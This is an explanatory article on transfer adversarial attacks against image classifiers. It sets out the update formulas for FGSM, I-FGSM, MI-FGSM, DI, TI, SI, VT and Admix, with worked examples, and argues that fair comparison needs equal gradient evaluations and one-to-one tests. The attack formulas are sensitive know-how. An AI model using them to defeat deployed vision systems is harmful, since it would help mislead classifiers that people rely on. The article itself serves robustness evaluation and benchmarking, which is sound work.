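# Fair comparison of adversarial attacks on image classifiers

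## How transfer attacks work and how their success is measured

An adversarial attack on an image classifier alters a photograph slightly, usually too little for a person to notice, so that the classifier puts it in the wrong class. In a transfer attack, the attacker cannot inspect the classifier under attack (the target model), so they compute the altered image on another model (the surrogate model) and rely on the same alteration working on both. Papers that propose such attacks rank them against older ones, and the ranking can depend on how the attacks are compared. Some attacks average gradients over several transformed or noisy versions of an image, called input copies. One such attack had seemed to beat an older one, but lost to it when *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gave both the same number of copies.

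Most people who rely on these rankings use them to test models. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), for instance, used attacks from TransferAttack, a public code library, to test four ordinary classifiers and four hardened against attack. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) describes attacks as a way to evaluate a model's robustness before deployment. A tester who picks a weak attack because a table made it look strong will judge the model safer than it is.

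Dong and colleagues suggest that attacks transfer because different models learn similar decision boundaries around the same image. A change that moves the image across the surrogate's boundary will often move it across the target's too. Because the boundaries are similar but not identical, most of the techniques described below are designed to find changes that do not depend on the surrogate's peculiarities.

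### The basic loop

A classifier assigns a probability to each class. The cross-entropy loss of an image x with true class y is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to y:

J(x, y) = −log p(y | x)

The loss is about 0.11 when the true class has a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 when it has a probability of 0.1. Training changes the model's weights to lower this loss, while an attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels to raise it.

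To decide how to change the pixel values, the attack computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, written ∇J(x, y). The gradient lists, for each pixel value, the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has three values per pixel, so its gradient has 150,528 entries. One gradient evaluation consists of a forward pass, from the image through the network to the loss, and a backward pass, from the loss to the pixels.

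The attack then keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, because the usual perturbation limit caps the change to each pixel value separately at some number ε. If the loss were a linear function of the pixels, the attack would increase the loss the most by moving every value by the full ε, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) makes this move in a single step.

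The loss is not linear, and over a large step the approximation fails. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore took many small steps of size α and recomputed the gradient after each. They called this the basic iterative method. Later papers call it I-FGSM:

x₀ = x

xₜ₊₁ = clip( xₜ + α · sign(∇J(xₜ, y)) )

Each pass through the second line is one iteration. The clip function keeps every pixel value within ε of its original and within the range from 0 to 255 that an image file can store. Kurakin and colleagues moved each value by 1 per iteration. Dong and colleagues set ε to 16 on the same scale and used ten iterations with a step of ε/10, or 1.6. Many later studies kept those settings, often writing the limit as 16/255. Ten steps of that size cannot change a value by more than ε in total, so only the clipping to the 0-to-255 range has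 any effect.

### Momentum

I-FGSM nearly always fools the surrogate but often fails on other models. Dong and colleagues computed adversarial images on a surrogate, Inception v3, and tested them on a related target, Inception v4. Both models sort images into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. FGSM, which takes a single step, fooled the surrogate 72.3% of the time and the target 28.2% of the time. I-FGSM fooled the surrogate every time but the target only 22.8% of the time. They attribute this to overfitting, in which the small steps lead to a local maximum of the loss that exists on the surrogate but not on the target.

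Their remedy was momentum, which lets earlier gradients keep some influence over the current step. The attack, MI-FGSM, maintains a running total g that starts at zero:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇J(xₜ, y) / ‖∇J(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = clip( xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁) )

The double bars stand for the sum of the absolute values of the entries. Dividing by that sum puts the gradients of all iterations on one scale. Dong and colleagues found this necessary because the magnitudes of the gradients vary from one iteration to the next. The decay factor μ sets how much weight gradients from earlier iterations keep. At μ = 0 the attack is the same as I-FGSM, and at the usual μ = 1 it adds up all the normalised gradients so far.

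A toy example with an image of three pixel values shows the difference. The limit is ε = 4, the step is α = 3, μ = 1, and the surrogate yields the two gradients below.

| | Pixel value A | Pixel value B | Pixel value C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 100 | 50 | 254 |
| First gradient | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| After iteration 1, either attack | 103 | 47 | 255 |
| Second gradient | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
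| After iteration 2, I-FGSM | 104 | 50 | 252 |
| After iteration 2, MI-FGSM | 104 | 46 | 252 |

The two attacks give the same result in the first iteration. Both would raise C to 257, but clipping stops it at 255. In the second iteration, both would raise A to 106, but the perturbation limit holds it at 104. They differ at B, where the new gradient is positive. I-FGSM therefore moves B back up to 50, undoing its first step. For MI-FGSM, the absolute values of the second gradient sum to 0.4, so the normalised gradient is (0.5, 0.25, −0.25) and the running total is (1.1, −0.05, −0.15). B's total is still slightly negative, so MI-FGSM lowers B again, to 44, and clipping brings it back to 46. Without normalisation, the second gradient would have had less weight than the first, and C would not have moved in the second iteration because its total would have been exactly zero.

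On the same pair of Inception models, MI-FGSM fooled 48.8% of images, compared with 22.8% for I-FGSM. Both attacks use the same number of gradient evaluations, which makes this comparison unusually fair.

### Where a new technique can enter

Everything in the loop depends on one quantity, the gradient, and one can write it in a more general form:

gradient = ∇L( T(xₜ), y; f )

Here L is the loss, T is a transformation of the image, and f is the surrogate. In I-FGSM, the loss is cross-entropy, T leaves the image unchanged, and f is an ordinary pretrained classifier. Zhao and colleagues sort iterative attacks by whether they change the input, the loss, the surrogate, or the rule that turns gradients into an update.

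Momentum is part of the update rule, and so is the change made by NI-FGSM, which Lin, Song and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*. NI-FGSM first moves in the direction of the accumulated gradient, to xₜ + α · μ · gₜ, and computes the next gradient there, so that the attack can adjust its direction before it updates the image.

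Input techniques borrow from data augmentation, which trains a model on altered copies of its images so that it generalises better. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) introduced DI, which resizes the image to a random size and pads the edges with zeros, with probability p at each iteration. TI makes the perturbation less sensitive to small shifts of the image, usually by smoothing the gradient with a fixed kernel instead of shifting the image many times. SI, also from Lin and colleagues, averages the gradients of five copies with their pixel values divided by 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. It relies on a classifier's loss hardly changing when an image gets darker, but Lin and colleagues put the stable range at scale factors from 0.1 to 1.3, which excludes their darkest copy, at one sixteenth.

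Feature-based attacks replace or supplement cross-entropy with a loss that pushes the activations of an intermediate layer as far as possible from those of the original image. The argument is that intermediate features are more generic than the last layer's outputs, which are specific to one model. Finally, an attacker can retrain the surrogate or change how gradients flow back through it. They can also attack several surrogates at once, as Dong and colleagues did by averaging the models' outputs before converting them to probabilities.

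Not all attacks fit this scheme. Some train a separate network to produce the perturbation in a single forward pass, without a loop. BMAT, introduced in *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Gao, 2026), learns a better starting perturbation and temporarily adapts the surrogate's weights while it does so.

Researchers also do not always agree on which category a technique belongs to. Variance tuning (VT), introduced by Wang and He (2021) in *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning*, samples 20 random neighbours of the current image, averages their gradients and subtracts the gradient of the image itself. It adds the difference to the gradient of the next iteration. Wang and He treat this as an improvement to the update rule, as do Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) in *Devling into Adversarial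 Transferability on Image Classification*. Zhao and colleagues count it as input augmentation because the neighbours are copies of the image with noise added. The last two groups both compare attacks within categories, so their choice of category determines which attacks VT is compared with.

Techniques that change different parts of the formula can be combined in one attack, although adding a second technique doesn't necessarily help. An attacker can resize the image, feed it to a retrained surrogate and accumulate the resulting gradient with momentum, and no step requires the others to change. Lin and colleagues built SI-NI-TI-DIM this way, with one technique for the update rule and three associated with the input. Techniques that change the same part can only sometimes be combined. Input transformations usually can, since an image can be shifted and then resized. MI-FGSM and NI-FGSM are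 different ways to compute the same running total, so *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) tested them as alternatives.

### Success rate and remaining accuracy

The standard measure is the success rate, the share of N perturbed test images that the target model misclassifies:

success rate = (1/N) · Σ 1[ f(x′ₙ) ≠ yₙ ]

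Here f is the target model, x′ₙ is the n-th perturbed image, yₙ is its true class, and the bracket equals 1 if the model misclassifies the image and 0 otherwise. This measures untargeted attacks, which succeed if the model predicts any wrong class. A targeted attack has to make the model predict one particular wrong class, which is much harder.

The formula also counts mistakes that the target would have made anyway. Dong and colleagues avoided this by using only images that all their models classified correctly before the attack. The problem returns when a study adds targets that were not used to choose the images. Zhao and colleagues, for example, tested a defended model that had undergone adversarial training, meaning it was trained on adversarial images. It classified 77.8% of the clean test images correctly, so it got 22.2% wrong without any attack. The baseline attack, PGD (I-FGSM,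 usually with a random starting point), had a "success rate" of 22.1% against this model, so it did not raise the error rate.

Including the surrogate model in an average also inflates the transfer success rate. Wang and colleagues report mean success rates of 27.7% for I-FGSM and 38.3% for MI-FGSM over thirteen models and defences, but one of the thirteen is the surrogate, which both attacks fool almost every time. Leaving it out lowers the means by five or six points, to about 21.7% and 33.1%, but doesn't change which attack ranks higher.

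Some studies report the target's accuracy on the perturbed images instead of the attack's success rate, so a lower number means a stronger attack. Li and colleagues chose accuracy because it is well defined for any model. A proper success rate needs clean images that every target classifies correctly, so they would have to choose new images for each new target. In one of their tests, I-FGSM left the targets with an average accuracy of 87.79%. All the targets had classified the clean images correctly, so this amounts to a success rate of about 12%. The average accuracy was slightly lower, at 86.16%, when they skipped the resizing and cropping that deployed classifiers normally apply to their inputs.

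One study reports a success rate of 12% for I-FGSM, while Dong and colleagues report 22.8%. Much of the gap probably comes from the perturbation limit, which was 8/255 in the first study and 16/255 in the second. Matching the stated settings does not make numbers from different papers comparable. Wang and He reran MI-FGSM from Inception v3 to Inception v4 with the same limit, number of iterations and decay factor as Dong and colleagues, and got 43.6% where the original paper has 48.8%. Each group drew its own 1,000 images. With that many images, the standard error of a rate near 50% is about 1.6 percentage points, so the draw alone would rarely produce a gap this large, and differences in software or model weights may well have contributed. Beating an old attack's published success rate by five points is therefore weak evidence that a new attack is better, and a fair comparison has to run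 both in the same experiment.

### What an attack costs

Running them together still leaves open how much computing each attack may use. For attacks that follow the basic loop the cost is a product:

cost = iterations × input copies × gradient evaluations per copy

MI-FGSM with ten iterations, one copy and one evaluation per copy uses 10 gradient evaluations. Wang and He's version of VT computes the gradient at the current image and at 20 neighbours in every iteration, which makes 10 × 21 × 1 = 210. When they transferred attacks from Inception v3 to Inception v4, adding VT to MI-FGSM raised the success rate from 43.6% to 71.7%, a large gain, but with 21 times as many gradient evaluations. These two success rates alone are not enough to determine how much of the gain was due to the variance rule and how much the extra evaluations would have produced if used in some other way.

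Combining attacks multiplies the number of evaluations. SI uses five copies of the image, so ten iterations take 50 evaluations. If each of VT's 21 gradients is an average over SI's five copies, ten iterations of the combined attack take 1,050. The last factor in the product exceeds one when, for example, the attacker uses several surrogates, because every copy must then pass through each of them.

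The number of iterations alone is therefore a poor measure of how much computation an attack uses. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about direct gradient attacks, some of which restart several times or search for good settings as they run. It counts forward and backward passes separately, so one gradient evaluation in the product above equals two of its "queries". The product also leaves out computation done before the loop begins. BMAT, for example, learns its starting perturbation over several rounds of updates before running its ordinary iterations.

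### Stacked and one-to-one comparisons

Researchers can compare a new attack A with an old attack B in two ways. In a stacked comparison, they add A to B and compare the pair with B alone. In a one-to-one comparison, they run A and B separately, each with only its core technique. Liu and colleagues' headline result for BMAT on ImageNet, a 26.2% gain in success rate, comes from a stacked comparison in which they added BMAT to 16 existing attacks. Zhao and colleagues used one-to-one comparisons, so they had to remove extra techniques that the original papers had included by default in some attacks.

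Even a one-to-one comparison needs a shared back-end, the optimiser that turns gradients into steps, because a core technique such as resizing images cannot produce an attack by itself. Wang and colleagues used MI-FGSM as the back-end for nearly every attack that does not change the update rule itself, whereas many of the original papers, according to Li and colleagues, tested their methods only on a basic back-end such as I-FGSM.

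## What adding Admix to SI shows about Admix

Admix is an input technique that blends a little of another photograph into the image before computing the gradient. Wang, He and colleagues (2021) reported in *Admix* that the technique transferred much better than SI, DI or TI. When Zhao and colleagues compared it one-to-one with those three and VT, it came last. The two groups tested different attacks, because Admix as published includes all of SI, and Zhao and colleagues removed that part.

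### Two techniques in one attack

SI averages the gradients of m darkened copies of the image, with m = 5 by default:

ḡ = (1/m) · Σᵢ ∇J( xₜ / 2ⁱ, y ),  i = 0, …, m − 1

Admix adds a step before the darkening. In every iteration it draws m₂ images from other classes, adds a fraction η of each one to the current image, and makes m₁ copies of each blend at the same brightness levels as SI:

ḡ = (1/(m₁ · m₂)) · Σₓ′ Σᵢ ∇J( (xₜ + η · x′) / 2ⁱ, y ),  i = 0, …, m₁ − 1

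Here x′ runs over the drawn images. The defaults are m₁ = 5, m₂ = 3 and η = 0.2. If a pixel has the value 100, SI computes gradients with it set to 100, 50, 25, 12.5 and 6.25. If the same pixel has the value 200 in one drawn image, Admix adds 40 and uses 140, 70, 35, 17.5 and 8.75. It repeats this with the other two drawn images. The label y is always that of the original image.

Admix is based on mixup, a training technique that blends two images and their labels. Wang and colleagues first tried mixup as an attack, with Inception v3 as the surrogate. It fooled Inception v4 44.2% of the time, against 43.6% for plain MI-FGSM, but success on the surrogate fell from 100% to 71.8%. They suspected that the second image was too prominent and that the blended label introduced gradients for the wrong class. Admix therefore keeps the second image faint and does not change the label.

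With the default settings, Admix uses 15 gradient evaluations per iteration and SI uses 5. DI uses one, as does TI when it smooths the gradient with a kernel. Over ten iterations, Admix uses 150 evaluations, SI uses 50, and DI and TI use 10 each. If η, the weight on the second photograph, is zero, Admix reduces to SI, which is why Wang and colleagues call SI a special case of Admix.

### What the original experiments compared

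Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks*, cite Admix as an example of a stacked comparison. In their revision of October 2023 they state that its paper tested only "Admix+SI vs. SI". No table in the Admix paper has that label. The main one lists four attacks by name, all with MI-FGSM as the back-end, a limit of 16/255 and ten iterations. These are its results with Inception v3 as the surrogate, for an ordinary target and for an adversarially trained one:

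| Attack | Gradient evaluations per iteration | Inception v4 | Adversarially trained Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DI | 1 | 64.3% | 19.9% |
| TI | 1 | 48.8% | 24.8% |
| SI | 5 | 69.4% | 32.5% |
| Admix | 15 | 82.6% | 39.0% |

The last two rows differ only in the mixing (and the extra gradients that come with it), so they compare scaling plus mixing with scaling alone, even though the comparison looks one-to-one. Zhao and colleagues are right about that pair, but their description leaves out the comparisons with DI and TI. Those are unequal in a different way, because Admix uses two techniques and 15 gradient evaluations, while DI and TI each use one technique and one evaluation. In a later version of *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, they changed the complaint to unequal numbers of copies, which fits the table better.

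Other tables in the Admix paper openly combine Admix with DI, with TI and with both, and compare each combination with the same one built on SI. Both attacks in each comparison include SI. When adversarial examples crafted on Inception v3 were tested on Inception v4, Admix raised the success rate from 85.0% to 90.5% with DI, from 71.8% to 83.9% with TI, and from 83.6% to 89.0% with both.

Admix uses three times as many gradients as SI in the main table, but two further experiments in the paper make it unlikely that the extra computation fully explains its 13-point gain there. In one, Wang and colleagues varied the number of mixed-in photographs. With one photograph, Admix uses five gradient evaluations per iteration, the same as SI, and it still transferred better than SI to all six targets. Adding photographs helped up to three. Beyond that, success tended to fall on ordinary targets but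 kept rising on adversarially trained ones.

The paper also tests cutmix, which pastes a patch of the second photograph into the first instead of blending the two, with the rest of the procedure unchanged. Cutmix did better than SI on ordinary targets, worse than SI on adversarially trained ones, and much worse than Admix overall. If the additional gradients produced most of Admix's gain, cutmix should have gained about as much. The paper therefore makes a good case that blending strengthens SI.

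Wang and colleagues kept the number of scaled copies, m₁, at 5 to match SI. Setting it to 1 would have tested blending without scaling. Their closest substitute for that test is a variant of mixup that keeps the original label, but it still blends in more of the second image than Admix does. This variant worked better than ordinary mixup and worse than Admix.

### The missing cell

Suppose that researchers invent attack A when attack B already exists. The success rates below are made up for illustration:

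| | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| Without A | 40% | 60% |
| With A | 50% | 68% |

A stacked comparison uses only the right-hand column and shows that adding A raises B's success rate by 8 points. A one-to-one comparison tests A alone (50%) against B alone (60%), and A's success rate is 10 points lower. Both results are correct. An attacker who already runs B should consider adding A, but one who wants to run a single technique should choose B.

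We can infer almost nothing from the right-hand column about how A does by itself. A could score 65% alone and still bring B from 60% to 68%, in which case replacing B with A would be an improvement. It could also score 40% alone, which would make it useless without B. The size of a stacked gain also depends on which attack came first. In this example, A adds 8 points to B, but B adds 18 points to A. If B had been the newer attack, its inventors could have reported a gain more than twice as large from the same four numbers.

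As with VT, part of the gain from stacking attacks may come from extra gradient evaluations. The comparison then needs either a version of B that uses as many gradient evaluations as the pair, or a version of the pair that uses fewer. The Admix paper's test with one photograph takes the second approach.

For Admix, the four cells are MI-FGSM or another plain back-end, mixing alone, scaling alone, and both together. The Admix paper reports three of them. Zhao and colleagues report the one it lacks, but not the combination:

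| | Admix paper, Inception v3 to Inception v4 | Zhao and colleagues, ResNet-50 to Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 43.6% | 43.6% |
| Mixing alone | not reported | 53.4% |
| Scaling alone | 69.4% | 61.8% |
| Both | 82.6% | not reported |

The identical figures in the first row are a coincidence. The columns come from different models, back-ends and numbers of iterations, so a number from one column cannot fill a gap in the other. Mixing helps in both columns, adding about 13 points to scaling in the first and about 10 points to a plain attack in the second, but both attacks with mixing also used more gradients.

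### Three later verdicts

Three groups have since tested Admix, each with its own settings. Their results seem to conflict, but the differences in settings explain much of this.

| | Zhao and colleagues | Wang and colleagues, 2026 | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of Admix | Mixing only | The published attack | Mixing and scaling |
| What they added it to | PGD | MI-FGSM | A combination of five techniques |
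| Copies per iteration | 5 for every input attack | No common number | 1 |
| Iterations | 50 | 10 | 100 |
| Perturbation limit | 16/255 | 16/255 | 8/255 |
| Measure | Success rate on Inception v3 | Mean success rate on 13 models and defences | Mean accuracy of the targets (lower is stronger) |
| SI | 61.8% | 47.9% | 43.12% |
| Admix | 53.4% | 56.6% | 44.11% |

Zhao and colleagues tested five input attacks, giving each one five copies of the image and only its core technique. They had to change SI slightly because its original formula halves the brightness with every copy, so extra copies soon become almost black (the tenth would have 1/512 of the original brightness). They instead drew the scale factors at random between 0.1 and 1, which also keeps them within the range where Lin and colleagues had found the loss to be stable.

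Adversarial examples crafted on ResNet-50 fooled Inception v3 69.8% of the time with DI, 67.1% with VT, 63.0% with TI, 61.8% with SI and 53.4% with Admix. Admix also had the lowest rate on the three other undefended targets, DenseNet-121, VGG-19 and a vision transformer. Each rate comes from 5,000 images, so its sampling error is below one percentage point, too small to explain the 8.4-point gap between SI and Admix.

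The result is less consistent outside these settings. At the tighter limit of 8/255, Admix beat SI on VGG-19 by 70.1% to 64.0% but did worse than SI on the other three models. Against Google's commercial image-recognition service, Admix had the highest success rate of the five attacks, at 67%, while the others were between 61% and 66%.

Zhao and colleagues attribute Admix's weakness to a lack of input diversity. They measured diversity as the change that each transformation causes in the logit of the model's top class, the raw score from which the model computes the probability. DI raised the logit by 0.23 on average, far more than TI (0.0017), SI (0.00039) or VT (0.000091), while Admix lowered it by 0.035. This explanation is doubtful because Admix comes last only if the sign of the change counts, and its change is the second largest in size. VT also came second on Inception v3, although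 it hardly changed the logit.

They also argue that a transformation that lowers the true class's score is unsuitable, because augmentation should preserve the label. The Admix paper treats the lower score as an advantage. It hypothesizes that blending in another class moves the image nearer to the decision boundary, where the gradient is a better guide. Neither study separates the effect of that movement from blending's other effects on the image.

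In Wang and colleagues' 2026 rerun of more than a hundred attacks, the published Admix attack, run on a momentum back-end, had a mean of 56.6%. The three baselines from Admix's own paper had means of 49.6% (DI), 47.9% (SI) and 38.8% (TI). These means include the surrogate, but Admix's lead over SI does not depend on it, since Admix beat SI on all twelve of the other models and defences.

Both this rerun and the study by Zhao and colleagues included attacks on Inception v3 from ResNet-50 with a limit of 16/255. Admix led SI by 67.7% to 52.1% in the rerun but trailed it by 53.4% to 61.8% in the other study, a swing of 24 points in the difference between the two attacks.

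Momentum is probably not the cause. Zhao and colleagues also combined their input attacks with MI-FGSM and found that the relative performance hardly changed. The number of iterations also differs and might contribute. The most likely cause is what the attack includes. The rerun leaves the detailed settings to its code library and doesn't set a common number of copies. If it used the original defaults, its Admix included SI's scaled copies and computed three gradients for every one that SI computed. Its ranking of the two would then repeat the stacked comparison of 2021 on newer models, which is perhaps unsurprising because Xiaosen Wang is the first author of both papers.

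Li and colleagues searched for the strongest combination of input techniques and optimisers for their benchmark, TA-Bench. The strongest used random noise, DI, TI, a momentum variant called PI-FGSM, and a technique that drops random patches of the perturbation. The target models' mean accuracy under this attack was 42.42%. Adding SI weakened the attack, raising accuracy to 43.12%, and adding Admix, which always included SI, weakened it further, raising accuracy to 44.11%.

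The difference between the last two figures is the effect of adding mixing to scaling, which the Admix paper also measured. Mixing causes a loss of about one point here, compared with a gain of several points in that paper. Li and colleagues computed only one transformed copy per iteration for every combination, so Admix got no extra computation. They suggest that dropping patches and then scaling or mixing distorts the image so much that it no longer resembles the surrogate's training data.

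They used default settings throughout and note that careful tuning might find better combinations. Their result also concerns attacks that include patch dropping, so it does not show that mixing is useless on a simpler back-end. But it does undermine the inference that because Admix improves SI, SI with DI, and SI with TI, it improves every attack it is added to.

### Whether Admix without scaling is still Admix

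A defender of Admix can object that Zhao and colleagues tested an attack nobody had proposed. The definition of the admix operation includes the scale factor, and the algorithm averages over scaled copies. Wang and colleagues chose η = 0.2 and three photographs by testing the full attack. Zhao and colleagues kept η = 0.2, but mixing alone might work best with a different value. Somebody who takes Admix from a code library to test a model will normally run it with scaling, so the figure of 53.4% is of little use to them.

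The objection is right about the name. Zhao and colleagues measured mixing, so "Admix is the weakest of five" is too broad a summary of what they found. But the Admix paper also makes a claim about mixing, since Wang and colleagues credit the improvement to information from other categories. Scaling had already been available for two years, so judging the new idea requires separating mixing from scaling.

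If the published package is the unit of comparison, it should also be compared with other packages. The obvious choice is SI combined with DI, which, like the Admix package, consists of two techniques, one of them SI. The Admix paper reports results for both packages, but in separate tables, and its text does not compare them. Both attacks used the same images, back-end, perturbation limit and number of iterations, and were transferred from each of four surrogates to six targets.

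| Surrogate | Targets on which SI + DI did better | Mean lead of SI + DI over Admix |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 6 of 6 | 4.1 points |
| Inception v4 | 6 of 6 | 3.1 points |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 4 of 6 | 0.5 points |
| ResNet-101 | 6 of 6 | 7.6 points |

SI with DI beat Admix in 22 of the 24 comparisons, by 3.8 points on average, and used five gradient evaluations per iteration to Admix's fifteen. Some of the leads are small enough to be noise with 1,000 images, but the direction is consistent. When attacks were transferred from ResNet-101 to an adversarially trained Inception v3, the success rate was 63.5% for SI with DI and 51.0% for Admix.

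So DI, the oldest of these input techniques, worked better with SI than mixing did, and took a third of the computation. This agrees with Zhao and colleagues' ranking of DI above Admix, and the comparison does not require removing a part of Admix. An attacker with enough computing power could still use all three, since adding mixing to SI and DI helped on every target in the same experiments.

### How often papers skipped the comparison

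Zhao and colleagues checked whether the papers behind 23 attacks included an "A vs. B" test against another attack in the same category. By their table, 13 did not. Five of those 13 could not have included one, because their attack was the first in its category. These attacks were MI-FGSM, DI, the feature-based attack TAP, SGM, which changes how gradients flow through the surrogate, and GAP, which trains a generator. Of the remaining 18 papers, 8 (44%) lacked a comparison that was possible. The figure also depends on the categories, since moving an attack such as VT to another category changes which attacks it should be compared with.

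TI appeared a year after DI, and both transform the input. The strongest attack in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) was TI-DIM, which combines TI and DI and fooled eight defences 82% of the time on average, using four surrogates. According to Zhao and colleagues, the paper did not directly compare TI with DI, so readers could not tell whether TI was a good replacement for DI.

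Later papers supplied the missing numbers. In the Admix paper's main table, DI beat TI in all 12 comparisons on ordinary targets, usually by more than ten points. On adversarially trained targets, TI won 10 out of 12, mostly by a few points. The stacked results in Lin and colleagues' tables have the same pattern. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, adding TI to DI lowered the success rate on Inception v4 from 67.7% to 66.1%, but raised it on an adversarially trained Inception v3 from 20.5% to 38.6%. A one-to-one test in 2019 could have shown that TI was specialised for attacking defended models.

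Zhao and colleagues conclude that TI is consistently worse than DI. In their experiments TI never did better, even on defended models. However, they implemented TI by shifting the image, while the Admix paper smoothed the gradient with a kernel. Both attacks also had little effect on their adversarially trained targets. On one of these, both had a success rate of 22.9%, less than one percentage point above PGD. Their results support the conclusion for ordinary targets and the image-shifting version of TI.

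The original evidence for SI has a similar gap. Lin and colleagues added SI and their new update rule, NI, together to DI, to TI and to the two combined. Adding them to DI alone raised the success rate from 67.7% to 84.7% for attacks made on Inception v3 and tested on Inception v4, but it changed two techniques at once and multiplied the number of gradients by five. They did not compare SI alone with DI. The Admix paper did so two years later on the same pair of models, and SI had a success rate of 69.4% with five input copies, compared with 64.3% for DI with one.

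## DI and VT with equal numbers of input copies

In the Admix paper, SI beat DI by five points but used five times as many gradients. VT uses even more, computing 21 gradients for every one that DI computes. Zhao and colleagues found that VT beat DI under those conditions but clearly lost when DI also used 20 input copies. Li and colleagues compared VT and two similar attacks with plain averaging of the same number of gradients, and plain averaging performed better.

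### What the attacks do to the image

DI shifts the image as well as resizing it, because the padding is also random. If an image 224 pixels wide shrinks to 202 pixels, for example, DI adds 22 rows and 22 columns of zeros around it, and the image may end up in a corner or near the middle. The backward pass carries the gradient through the padding and resizing to the original pixels. Zhao and colleagues enlarged images by up to 10% instead of shrinking them, and used p = 0.7.

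TI only shifts the image. Zhao and colleagues moved it by up to two pixels in each direction, which allows 25 positions. A version of TI that needs less computation smooths one gradient with a kernel. It assumes that networks respond in nearly the same way to a slightly shifted image. If they do, the gradient for the shifted image is nearly a shifted copy of the original gradient, so averaging over many shifts amounts to blurring the original gradient. Li and colleagues instead moved the image by up to three pixels because this works better in many implementations than smoothing with a 7 × 7 kernel.

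VT creates its N = 20 neighbours by adding a random number rᵢ to every pixel value. These numbers lie between −1.5ε and 1.5ε, or between −24 and 24 when the perturbation limit is 16. In symbols, its correction is:

vₜ = (1/N) · Σᵢ ∇J(xₜ + rᵢ, y) − ∇J(xₜ, y)

The next iteration adds this correction to its own gradient before the momentum step:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + (∇J(xₜ, y) + vₜ₋₁) / ‖∇J(xₜ, y) + vₜ₋₁‖₁

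Suppose the gradient for one pixel value is 0.6, but its average over the neighbours is 0.2, so the correction is −0.4. If the next plain gradient is 0.3, the corrected gradient is −0.1, and its sign has changed. Wang and He reason that a gradient so different from those nearby is unreliable and probably specific to the surrogate.

### Why averaging over copies helps

Like SI, all three techniques can average gradients over m copies per iteration:

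ḡ = (1/m) · Σₖ ∇J( Tₖ(xₜ), y ),  k = 1, …, m

Here each Tₖ is a new random resize, shift or addition of noise.

Averaging helps because it preserves the part of the gradient that the copies share and shrinks the part that varies between them. Suppose the gradient at one pixel value has a mean of 0.1 over all possible copies and a standard deviation of 0.3. The attack uses only the sign, which should be positive here. If the variation is normally distributed, the sign is right 63% of the time with one copy, 77% with the average of five copies, and 93% with the average of 20. The standard deviation of the average falls with the square root of m, so each extra copy helps less than the one before.

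Even with one copy per iteration, DI does some averaging, because it draws a new size and position each time and momentum adds up the resulting gradients. But those gradients come from different points along the attack's path, and ten iterations produce only ten gradients.

Jiang and Chen (2026), in *The Scissors Effect*, measured the reduction in noise directly. They estimated how much a surrogate's gradient varies when the image changes by at most 1/255 per pixel value, and compared this variance with that of an average over 20 DI copies. On a standard ResNet-50, the averaged gradient had 5.7% of the variance of a single gradient of the untransformed image, close to the 5% expected from 20 independent copies. On Inception v3, it had 43% (95% interval 22% to 73%).

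Averaging gradients over resized images also introduces a bias. The average estimates a different gradient from that of the original image, and using more copies does not remove the difference. Jiang and Chen found this bias to be large. On ResNet-50, the distance between the averaged gradient and the original one was 93% of the original's length. Whether a transformation improves transfer therefore depends on how much noise the averaging removes and whether the new direction is less effective against the target model.

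### The copy-count experiment

Zhao and colleagues computed adversarial images on Inception v3 and tested them on ResNet-50. When both attacks used 20 input copies, DI had a success rate of 76.46%, which was 7.84 points higher than VT's 68.62%. With only one copy, DI's success rate was 65.38%, or 3.24 points lower than VT's with 20. Increasing DI's copies from one to 20 therefore raised its success rate by 11.08 points, more than three times VT's lead in the unequal comparison.

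They drew 5,000 images from the ImageNet validation set, normally five per class. The four convolutional models in the study had classified all of them correctly. At that sample size, each success rate has a standard error of about 0.65 points, so neither difference is likely to be due to the choice of images. The randomness of the attacks does not explain the reversal either. When Zhao and colleagues repeated their experiments five times on sets of 1,000 images, the standard deviation of a success rate never exceeded 1.3 points.

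The full experiment tested DI, TI, SI, VT and Admix, each with 1, 5 and 20 copies, against three targets (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and VGG-19). Zhao and colleagues plotted most of these results and printed exact values only for the example above. Every attack improved with more copies. Zhao and colleagues conclude that DI and TI consistently performed best. In their earlier paper on the same experiment, they made the weaker claim that DI was always first and TI "often" second.

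The weaker claim fits their other results better. These are the success rates for attacks from ResNet-50 with five copies each:

| Target | DI, 16/255 | TI, 16/255 | VT, 16/255 | DI, 8/255 | TI, 8/255 | VT, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 99.0% | 96.9% | 95.4% | 91.6% | 85.6% | 76.7% |
| VGG-19 | 99.1% | 96.1% | 92.5% | 92.6% | 84.8% | 72.7% |
| Inception v3 | 69.8% | 63.0% | 67.1% | 46.4% | 41.5% | 41.1% |
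| Vision transformer | 36.9% | 34.5% | 35.9% | 20.7% | 19.3% | 18.0% |

DI comes first in all eight comparisons. VT beats TI on Inception v3 and the vision transformer at the looser perturbation limit of 16/255, and TI beats VT in the other six. The attacks differ more clearly at the tighter limit of 8/255. On VGG-19, DI leads VT by 19.9 points at 8/255 but by 6.6 at 16/255, where all three attacks fool VGG-19 and DenseNet-121 so often that they have little room to differ.

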